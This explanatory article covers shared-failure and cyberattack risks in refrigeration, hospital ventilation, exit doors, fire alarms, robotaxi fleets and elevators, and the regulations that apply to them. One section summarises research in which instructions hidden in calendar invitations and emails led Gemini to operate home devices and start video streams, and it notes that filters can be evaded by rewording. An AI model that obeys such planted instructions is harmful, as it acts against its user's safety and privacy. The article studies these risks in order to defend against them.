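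On November 5, five American agencies warned that an attacker could force refrigeration units to heat continuously and hide the real temperature from staff, according to Help Net Security's *US agencies warn attackers are targeting refrigeration systems* (2026). The agencies mention a fire hazard, but most of the danger to the public is indirect, because people might eat food or take medicine that had become too warm.

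These attacks weaken the argument that an intruder has to study each building separately. A cold room does much the same job in every supermarket, and an attacker needs little engineering knowledge to see that warming it will spoil the stock. But hospital heating and smoke control in towers vary much more between buildings.

The agencies recommend that operators set reasonable temperature limits in the devices downstream of the controller, so that these devices stay in a safe range whatever the controller commands, even after a break-in. They also want an alert when a temperature leaves that range. A week later, Germany's federal cybersecurity office was still telling operators to check whether their cooling systems were reachable from the internet, according to Deutschlandfunk's *BSI warnt vor anhaltenden IT-Schwachstellen in Kühlsystemen* (2026).

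### Hospital ventilation

To control infection, hospitals keep operating rooms at a slightly higher air pressure than the corridor, so that air flows outward and germs don't enter. Isolation rooms for patients with airborne diseases have a lower pressure than the corridor, which draws air inward and stops germs from escaping. If the fans stop, the pressure difference soon disappears. If they run at the wrong speeds, air may flow in the wrong direction.

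The rate of ventilation also determines how long germs stay in the air. If fresh or filtered air replaces the room's volume n times an hour and mixes well, the time needed to remove 99 percent of airborne particles is

t = ln(100) / n

in hours. Isolation rooms in new American hospitals need 12 air changes an hour, which gives 23 minutes. At two changes an hour, the same cleaning would take 2 hours and 18 minutes. The formula assumes that the patient has left the room and no longer adds particles.

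A ventilation fault in a hospital raises the risk of infection but rarely injures anyone immediately. Some patients will not fall ill, and those who do may show symptoms days later, so the hospital might never connect their illness with the fault. A small error that goes unnoticed for weeks could therefore do more harm than a complete failure that staff notice right away.

Isolation rooms usually have a pressure monitor at the door. If the monitor has its own sensor, it will show reversed airflow even when the supervisor's screen displays normal values, but a monitor that only repeats the controller's reading would not. Once warned, nurses can close the door, wear respirators and bring in a portable filter, and surgeons can postpone operations that have not begun.

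### Doors that must open

American and European rules are based on the principle that people must be able to leave. NFPA 101, the safety code that many American states and cities use, generally requires exit doors to open from the inside without a key, a tool or special knowledge. On most of these doors, the electronics control only entry. A handle on the inside pulls back the latch mechanically, so software cannot hold the door shut. European standards describe similar hardware, including bars that release the door when a crowd pushes against them.

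An attack on hotel locks can keep guests out of their rooms but should not trap them inside, because the doors normally open from the inside without a card. Dark Reading mentions a 2016 ransomware attack that affected room locks at an Austrian hotel.

A magnetic lock needs more safeguards, because it has no latch for a handle to pull back. An electromagnet holds the door until something switches off the current. Where NFPA 101 allows such a lock with a sensor that detects people approaching from inside, it requires several independent ways of releasing it:

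- The door unlocks when the sensor detects someone.
- It unlocks when the sensor or the lock loses power.
- It unlocks when the building's fire alarm or sprinkler system operates.
- A marked button beside the door cuts the power to the lock directly, without relying on the lock's electronics, and keeps it off for at least 30 seconds.

The button is the important safeguard against faulty or malicious software. The program that runs the lock might ignore the sensor and the fire alarm, but it cannot keep the door locked once the button cuts the current to the magnet.

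That protection depends on how the button is wired. If an installer connects it to the access controller, so that the controller has to release the lock, a frozen controller could keep people inside. The door would work normally in everyday use and pass a quick inspection, but an inspector can detect the mistake by testing the button while the controller is switched off.

The code also permits some doors to stay locked for 15 seconds, or 30 with official approval, after a person starts to push. An alarm sounds during the delay, which helps shops catch thieves. A fire alarm or a power failure must cancel the delay. Prisons and certain hospital wards may keep people locked in. The rules there rely on staff who can release them, so training and spare keys matter more than in an office.

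A false alarm could unlock every controlled exit in a building and leave it open to burglars. Owners sometimes respond by adding locks or chains, which are far more dangerous in a fire than a software fault in a properly wired door.

### Fire alarms and smoke control

NFPA 72, the American fire alarm code, requires the alarm system to work even if the building's other electronics fail. The system needs its own backup power, normally enough for 24 hours on standby followed by at least five minutes of alarm. It may share equipment with other building systems, but a fault in those systems must not interfere with the fire functions. The European EN 54 standards set requirements for detectors, control panels and power supplies.

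A fire alarm still has to signal other building systems, since it may recall elevators, release doors and stop fans. The simplest link is an isolated wire that carries only the alarm signal, like the one that can recall an elevator.

A network link can carry details that help maintenance staff and firefighters, such as which detector reacted and whether its battery is low. Some links also let a workstation silence an alarm, reset the panel or switch off a detector. The fire system still has its own wiring and batteries, but its independence then depends partly on the software that accepts or rejects these commands. According to tab's article on certificates, owners can now monitor or maintain fire alarm systems remotely, along with heating, cameras and access control.

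Owners can keep most of the benefit by letting the panel send information out but not receive commands, so that someone has to be at the panel to make changes. A technician then has to visit the building even for small jobs. If the alarm fails, people can still notice a fire and shout, and ordinary sprinklers still work. Heat breaks a small glass bulb in the sprinkler head nearest the fire, and water flows without any signal from a computer, provided the pipes have enough pressure.

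Smoke control is harder to separate from a building's other systems. Fans may push air into a stairwell to keep smoke out, or extract smoke from a burning floor. Some buildings have dedicated smoke-control fans. Others use the ordinary ventilation fans, so the controllers that keep offices comfortable also perform a safety function. A wrong command could then draw smoke toward people trying to escape.

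Dedicated fans are easier to protect from the building network, but the owner has to pay for them and test them regularly, because a broken one can go unnoticed for months. Shared fans run every day, so staff will probably notice a broken motor.

Larger American buildings usually have a panel that lets firefighters override the automatic controls and start or stop the smoke control fans. Like the exit button, the panel protects best when its commands reach the fans without passing through the ordinary software. Many fire dampers, which stop flames and hot gases from spreading through ducts, have a metal link that melts at about 74°C (165°F) and lets the damper close. Cooler smoke may pass through before the link melts, and it can poison people far from the fire.

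### Learned controllers and fixed limits

A conventional heating controller follows rules that an engineer wrote. A learned controller uses a model trained on the building's records, or on a simulation, to predict how different settings will affect the temperature and to choose ones that save energy. In 2018, Google gave such a program direct control of cooling at several of its data centers. Every five minutes, the cloud-based program read thousands of sensors and chose new settings. The local control system checked these settings against fixed limits before applying them, and staff could take over at any time.

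Suppose an engineer has limited an apartment's target temperature to between 18 and 24°C. If the model sends a target of 35°C, the local controller uses 24°C. The check is simple enough to test completely, and it works the same way whether the bad target came from a training error, an intruder or a sensor fault.

Limiting settings to a permitted range cannot correct a bad choice within that range, such as leaving every apartment at 18°C through a cold night. The building also needs a rule that limits how quickly settings can change, because a model that keeps switching a large pump on and off could break the pump without leaving the range. The limits offer little protection if the account that updates the model can also change them.

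Copies of one model controlling many buildings are more likely than robotaxis to make the same mistake at the same time, because all the buildings in a city have the same weather. If a heat wave is more extreme than any in the training data, every copy may respond wrongly on the same afternoon. Conventional rules can also fail in a heat wave, but an engineer can read them beforehand. A sensible safeguard is to return control to simple rules whenever the weather is outside the model's training range.

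### Assistants that operate devices

Language-model assistants pose a different risk because they read text from strangers and can also operate equipment. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes 14 attacks on Google's Gemini in its web and mobile versions and in Google Assistant. The researchers hid instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. When the user later asked a question that made the assistant read the text, it could follow the hidden instructions as though they had come from the user.

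Some of the attacks made Gemini switch off lights, open window shutters and turn on a boiler in a demonstration home. Other attacks took over different applications on the same device, for example to start a video stream of the user. Gemini was a commercial product in use at the time, so the result is more directly relevant than the driving experiments with misleading signs. It shows that the attacks were possible in a home, but does not measure how often they would succeed against ordinary users.

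The researchers also assessed the risks with a method adapted from car cybersecurity and rated 73 percent of them high to critical. The ratings combine their judgments of how likely and how serious each attack would be, and cover data theft and spying as well as physical harm. The figure does not mean that 73 percent of attacks succeed or that most could injure someone.

Google learned of the attacks before publication and added defenses, including filters for hidden instructions and requests for the user to confirm certain actions. The researchers estimated that these measures could reduce the risks to between very low and medium. Filters are easier to get around than confirmation requests, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until it passes. However, people who see many confirmation requests may approve them without reading.

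Unlike a misleading road sign, an invitation can reach thousands of people at almost no cost. The homes would still be unlikely to react together, because each user has to ask the assistant something first, and users do this at different times. A company that gave an assistant control of hundreds of buildings would lose that protection, since one hidden instruction could lead to commands in all of them. The company could restore some protection by letting the assistant only propose changes that affect more than one building, and requiring staff to approve them on a separate screen.

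## What the safety rules prove and what they leave out

An elevator's governor, a boiler's limit switch and a car's collision check protect people only if the maker builds them properly and somebody verifies the work. Technical standards describe how to do both, though most are voluntary until a law, a regulator or a customer requires them. Separate standards cover parts that break, working equipment that responds wrongly to a situation, and attacks.

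### Faults, misjudgments and attacks

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with malfunctions. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles. Under ISO 26262, engineers list the hazards a malfunction could cause and grade each one by how severe the injuries could be, how often a car is in that situation, and how well a driver could control it. The grade determines how strictly they must design and test the part. For the highest grade, the usual target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours of operation. If the 8,000 robotaxis that Waymo plans to have by the end of 2026 each drove 5,000 hours a year, a function that just met this target would fail dangerously about once every two and a half years across the fleet.

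The failure-rate target applies only to hardware that breaks at random. A software bug is in every copy from the start, so the standards treat it as a systematic fault and set no failure rate for it. Instead, they prescribe methods for writing, reviewing and testing the code. Compliance is therefore good evidence that parts will rarely break in individual cars, but weaker evidence that the cars don't all share a mistake. IEC 61508 does require engineers to consider whether a single cause could make several parts fail together, but only for the duplicate parts of one safety system, not across thousands of separate machines.

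ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, such as when a working camera may miss a pedestrian against a low sun. Engineers sort driving situations by whether they are known and whether the car handles them safely. They then use test drives and simulation to search for unknown dangerous situations, but they can never show that they have found them all. San Francisco's blackout fits this standard better than ISO 26262, because many cars waited at dark signals even though nothing in them had broken.

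Neither of these vehicle standards covers attacks, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434 for vehicles and IEC 62443 for industrial controls, including those in elevators. Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers rate each possible attack by the harm it could do and how feasible it is. A common way to rate feasibility considers the time, expertise, inside knowledge and equipment an attacker would need. AI may reduce the time and expertise needed, so a feasibility rating from a few years ago could now be too low even if the car has not changed. The standard's example scale for physical harm stops at life-threatening or fatal injury, so an attack that could kill one person gets the same grade as one that could kill hundreds.

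### What a safety case claims

A safety case brings this work together. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes it as a structured set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. UL 4600, the best-known standard for driverless vehicles, lists the subjects a safety case has to address and requires an independent assessment of the argument, but sets no pass mark. Philip Koopman, who called for proof of earthquake readiness after the San Francisco blackout, led the drafting of UL 4600.

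Suppose an operator claims that a car that loses its data connection does not expose anyone to unreasonable risk. With invented figures, the argument might rest on three smaller claims:

| Supporting claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The car detects the loss within a second | Road tests with the connection switched off |
| In 98 cases out of 100, it then parks clear of traffic | Track tests, and simulations of the streets it serves |
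| If it stops in a lane, a crew removes it within an hour | Records of past recoveries |

This argument is reasonable for one car. Koopman applies the same percentage to a fleet in an interview with Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* If 98 percent of 1,000 cars respond correctly, 20 do not. Ten crews, each taking half an hour per car, could clear those 20 in an hour, so the third claim would barely hold.

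With 8,000 cars, 160 would be stuck and the same crews would need eight hours. The argument would fail because the fleet had grown, even though each car performed as before. It would fail much more badly if the cars' failures were not independent. An update that broke the parking function could leave all 1,000 cars in the original fleet in traffic, and clearing them would take 50 hours. The recovery records would still be accurate, but only for crews collecting one car at a time.

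A fleet-wide claim would be that no single cause can leave more cars stuck than crews can clear within an hour. To support it, the operator would have to list everything the cars share, such as the update service, the learned model, the mobile network and the assistance center, and give evidence for each that only a limited number of cars could fail. Staged updates limit how many cars a faulty update can reach at once. A mobile network outage has no such limit, so the operator would have to show that nearly all the cars could park without help.

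### The law on driverless cars

Two treaties govern the United Nations vehicle rules. Under the 1958 Agreement, an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and other member countries accept the approval. The 1998 Agreement produces global technical regulations, which each country must then adopt into its own law. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that UN experts developed a text on driverless vehicles under each treaty at the same time, to keep the technical requirements consistent.

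Two older regulations under the 1958 Agreement cover security, and the EU has applied both to all new cars since July 2024. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to run an audited system for managing cybersecurity and to assess the risks to each vehicle type, including attacks through the manufacturer's servers. UN Regulation 156 requires a similar audited system for managing software updates. If an update fails, the car must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state. The regulation does not limit how many cars may receive an update on the same night.

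The UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the two new texts on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The text under the 1958 Agreement, UN Regulation 185, can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, still lists it as a draft. Countries have six months from the notice to object, and the regulation will fail if more than a fifth of them do. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected both texts to take effect in about a month, which was too early for Regulation 185.

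The text under the 1998 Agreement does not bind anyone directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) says each member country should start the process of adopting all or part of it, or explain in writing why it cannot.

According to UN News, manufacturers will have to provide an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system, evidence that their simulations are credible, continuous monitoring after launch, and a data recorder in each vehicle. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human. Japan's delegate told the forum in March that the rules depend more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

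Regulators have good reason to work this way, because no test track can reproduce every street. But the result depends on how good the safety case is and who reviews it. In comments to American regulators, Consumer Reports (2026) supports most of the UN text but objects that comparing a system with a competent and careful driver means little until somebody defines how to measure it. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them a beginning rather than definitive validation of the technology.

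National systems differ mainly in who checks a car before it carries passengers.

| Place | Check before service | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that apply UN Regulation 185 | An authority approves the vehicle type and reviews the safety case | Not yet in force |
| European Union | Type approval under the EU's own 2022 regulation | In force |
| United States | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles | In force, with changes under study |
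| California | Two state agencies issue permits | In force, with stricter emergency duties since July |
| Great Britain | The government authorizes vehicles and licenses operators of driverless services | Law passed in 2024; the government planned to apply it fully in late 2027 |
| China | Officials issue permits for pilot areas | Mandatory national standard in draft |

The EU regulation (EUR-Lex) already combines performance tests with a safety management system and documents in which the manufacturer shows that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk. China's draft may be stricter than the UN text. China's delegate said in January that the country was basing its national rule on the UN draft and adding more detailed provisions, according to the GlobalAutoRegs record.

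In the United States, no federal agency approves cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and require recalls afterward. Those standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes and lights. NHTSA has examined 81 of them to see how they could apply to cars without ordinary driver controls. The country has not joined the 1958 Agreement, so UN Regulations 155 and 156 do not bind it, and no comparable federal safety standard covers vehicle cybersecurity.

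Consumer Reports warns that safety cases could become a documentation exercise if the United States adopts them but lets each company judge its own. It wants an agency or an independent expert to evaluate the claims. Outside review is especially important for shared failures. An operator can check most claims about single cars against its own driving data, but it may have no data on its whole fleet failing at once. Claims about a fleet-wide failure would then depend on reasoning, which outsiders are better placed to challenge. The federal standards proposed after the San Francisco stoppages would address only blocked emergency crews, which are one result of a mass stop.

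California comes closer to regulating fleets, because its permits and emergency exclusion zones apply to a company's whole service. Britain's law separates the maker's responsibilities from those of the company that runs a driverless service, which matters where the two are different companies, as in Dubai.

### The law on elevators and building controls

American states and cities individually adopt the elevator safety code, ASME A17.1. Fabris (2023), in *Latest version of elevator safety code has more than 100 changes*, reported that a new edition would add provisions on remote operation and cybersecurity. Some places adopt each edition automatically, but others were still following codes from 20 years earlier. A manufacturer may build the same secure controller for every city, but inspectors in some cities would have no local rule to check it against.

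Germany instead added security to an existing duty. Under TRBS 1115-1, a technical rule from March 2023, operators of elevators subject to official monitoring must consider cyberattacks in their hazard assessments. According to Maintworld, they must at least protect the safety-related measuring and control devices and document their measures. For many elevators, a locked cabinet or a good password may be enough.

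Two EU laws regulate the products themselves. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, requires that connecting a machine to another device not create a hazardous situation, and that controls withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause one. Passenger elevators have their own directive, which applies the machinery requirements to hazards it does not cover.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and can exchange data, including building controllers. Makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 11, 2026. From December 11, 2027, they must also design products securely and supply security updates. The act excludes cars that fall under the EU's vehicle approval rules.

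The ISO draft on elevator cybersecurity, ISO/DIS 8102-20:2026, is meant to help elevator makers comply with both laws, and its annexes match its requirements to those in the laws. Makers would have to consider threats over the elevator's whole life, try to break into their own products, use testers with some independence, and list the software components. National standards bodies voted on the draft between April and June 2026, and a standards catalog gives November 2027 as the publication date. If the EU then formally recognizes the standard under the Machinery Regulation, authorities will presume that an elevator meeting it also meets the corresponding legal requirements. Many makers' legal checks could therefore miss whatever the standard omits.

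### Approval of one vehicle or building at a time

The UN rules already cover more than individual cars, since approval of a vehicle type applies to every car of that type and the rules also require an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety. But the draft guidance explains how to apply the requirements to particular vehicles or vehicle types, and NHTSA's outline of the global text mentions no test of many cars failing together.

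The closest thing to a fleet requirement is a rule that a driverless car must not disrupt traffic unreasonably. A British proposal from April 2026, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would clarify that normal driving does not break this rule. Its examples are a car using an on-ramp, slowing for traffic lights and waiting to turn across traffic, all of which involve one car in ordinary conditions. An authority could still decide that 100 cars stopped on a ring road disrupt traffic unreasonably. The guidance could settle whether the rule covers such cases by adding an example in which every car of a type loses its connection at the same time.

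The safety rules for elevators and buildings largely leave out failures that affect many installations at once. Inspectors examine each installation separately, and the ISO draft sets requirements for the elevator and its connections. A maker could meet these requirements in every elevator it sells without estimating how many would stop if its update service sent out a faulty file. The draft's protections for people during an update limit the harm in each elevator but not the number of elevators affected.

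### Equipment already installed

The ISO draft explicitly excludes elevators installed before its publication. The Cyber Resilience Act's design rules also exclude products already on the market when the rules take effect, unless someone substantially modifies a product later. Makers must still report exploited vulnerabilities in these older products.

Elevators last for decades, so the exemption will matter for a long time. If each one lasts 25 years and owners replace them at an even rate, half of all elevators would still predate the standard in spring 2040, even if every new one met it from November 2027.

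The most worrying cases are old elevators with new data links. An owner may add a remote monitoring unit to a controller whose designers never expected one. The new unit would have to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act if its maker sold it after December 2027, but the old controller would not. An old elevator with mechanical protections and no data link is also exempt, but that exemption does little harm. Germany's rule covers elevators of any age because it places the duty on the operator.

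Robotaxis are less of a problem in this respect because they are mostly new and their operators can change the software in all of them within days. A state can also attach new conditions to an operator's permit, as California did, without waiting for the company to replace its cars.

### Services outside the machine

The ISO draft covers an elevator's interfaces to external systems but not the systems themselves, such as a maintenance service. An elevator that met the standard might still accept commands from a hijacked maintenance service that used genuine credentials. With a maintenance company as large as Fain Ascensores, the security of the service could matter more than that of any single elevator.

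Other laws cover part of what the safety rules leave out. The Cyber Resilience Act covers a manufacturer's own remote service if the product needs that service to perform one of its functions, but it may not cover a service run by an independent maintenance company. In countries that apply UN Regulation 155, carmakers must consider attacks through their servers, so cloud services for cars are in scope there.

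The rules on remote help for driverless cars are less settled. Regulation 185 refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only "remote termination", according to a proposal summarized by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The proposal calls for the UN experts to define remote monitoring, assistance and intervention and to specify which of them the regulation covers. Without those definitions, two authorities could reasonably disagree about whether a shortage of remote assistants, like the one in San Francisco, is a fault in the approved vehicle or merely poor service.

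The National Transport Commission, which advises Australian governments on transport law, has proposed a more direct rule, under which the company responsible for a driving system would have a duty to keep remote driving as safe as is reasonably practicable. The commission lists disruptions to remote operation centers among the risks. The duty would cover the staff and buildings that support a fleet, though "reasonably practicable" doesn't settle how many spare staff a company has to pay for.

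### Owners without the expertise

Elevator and building owners have security duties, at least in Germany. The ISO draft does not cover the owner's role, but it requires suppliers to provide instructions for keeping the equipment secure. These must explain, among other things, how to check that an update is genuine, which accounts the elevator needs, and how to report a vulnerability.

Good instructions help only owners who can follow them. A hospital may have engineers who can, but a small apartment building may have only a part-time manager. Maintworld's article says approved monitoring agencies can support operators, but its author works for TÜV SÜD, which sells such help. A small owner who hired such an agency would depend on it to judge the risks, including those created by other contractors.

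The evidence that owners lack expertise is only suggestive. In the KNX lock-outs and the refrigeration attacks, people had left controls reachable from the internet, which a competent security check should have found. Nobody appears to have measured how common such mistakes are among elevator owners. Robotaxi operators are an exception because they employ large software teams, but outsiders cannot easily check those teams' work.

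Placing duties on whoever can affect many machines would be more efficient. An elevator manufacturer can make secure settings the default for every customer, so thousands of owners don't each have to learn to change the settings themselves. Owners would still have to control physical access and decide which contractors may connect.

### Failures that cross sectors

It is harder to test whether anybody checks for failures across sectors, because no single text could prove that nobody does. Some governments study such risks. An EU directive on critical services required member countries to complete risk assessments by January 2026 that included risks spanning several sectors. The directive covers transport, energy and health, but has no separate category for elevators or commercial buildings. In the United States, CISA has long coordinated work across critical infrastructure, including transportation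 and commercial facilities.

These bodies study and advise, and the vehicle, elevator and product rules described above do not require anyone to show that a city could cope if its robotaxis, elevators and building controls failed on the same day. A vehicle authority may accept that the fire department will move stranded cars, while an elevator inspector may assume that the same department will free trapped passengers. Each assumption may be sound on its own, but the department might have to do both at once.

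A new agency would be expensive, and the failure it would address has never happened. A city could instead add up the help that operators expect from the fire department in their emergency plans and compare the total with the number of crews on duty. The city would not need access to anyone's source code, and the comparison would also be useful for earthquakes and ordinary blackouts.

### Crash records and emergency drills

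Koopman and Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser who wants federal rules on remote operations, told Cyprus Mail that operators should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size, to show that they can handle large-scale failures.

Koopman has also suggested a full rehearsal in San Francisco. According to Yoshida, American aviation rules require airports to hold full-scale emergency exercises every three years. Koopman took part in one as a child, in which volunteers with painted wounds lay around a runway and real ambulances collected them. A rehearsal can reveal a wrong phone number or a hospital missing from a list. San Francisco dispatchers learned during a real emergency that Waymo's hotline was overloaded, which they could have found out in an exercise.

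The operators' best defense is their crash record. In 2025 Waymo's researchers published a comparison based on 56.7 million miles without a human driver. They found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than they would have expected from human drivers in the same areas. The company has an interest in the result, but the researchers published their methods and outsiders can check many of the crash reports. If the result is even roughly right, rules that delay the cars will also leave some people injured in crashes the cars would have avoided.

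A crash rate is very weak evidence about a rare failure that affects every car in a fleet. If such failures happened every 20 months on average, an operator would still have a 5 percent chance of going five years without one. To show with 95 percent confidence that they happen no more than once every 100 years on average, the operator would need 300 years without a failure. Adding cars doesn't help much. Ten times as many cars will cover ten times as many miles, but the operator still has only one fleet, and its software changes every few weeks or months.

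Official crash reports also omit much of the relevant information. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and in 2026 it sought approval to continue the program with simpler requirements. Consumer Reports wants the reports to include miles driven, because crash counts mean little without them. It also wants companies to state whether the car had tried to reach a minimal risk condition or received remote help. These additions would improve the reports, but the reports would still leave out delayed ambulances.

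The crash record still matters. Suppose a fleet prevents 100 serious injuries a year, but once in 20 years a shared failure seriously injures 500 people. The failure would add an average of 25 serious injuries a year, so the fleet would prevent far more harm than it caused. Regulators might nevertheless insist on better protection, because 500 people injured in one morning could overwhelm a city's hospitals, while 25 a year would not. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how often such a failure would happen or how large it would be.

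Operators also argue that expanding in stages exposes problems while fleets are still small. Staged growth does expose defects in single cars early, but problems of scale may appear only after the fleet has reached the size that causes them. Waymo has grown slowly since Google began the project in 2009, yet its procedure for dark signals worked well enough until the fleet grew, and the company changed it after the blackout.

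Permits tied to fleet size would make an operator look for those problems before expanding. They would be most useful if they required a specific demonstration, such as recalling all the company's cars from one district while its main assistance center was offline. The test would cost an evening's revenue and disrupt some streets. The city could not rehearse a hijacking on public roads this way, so evidence on that danger would have to come from independent attempts to break into the systems and from technical limits on how many cars one account can command.
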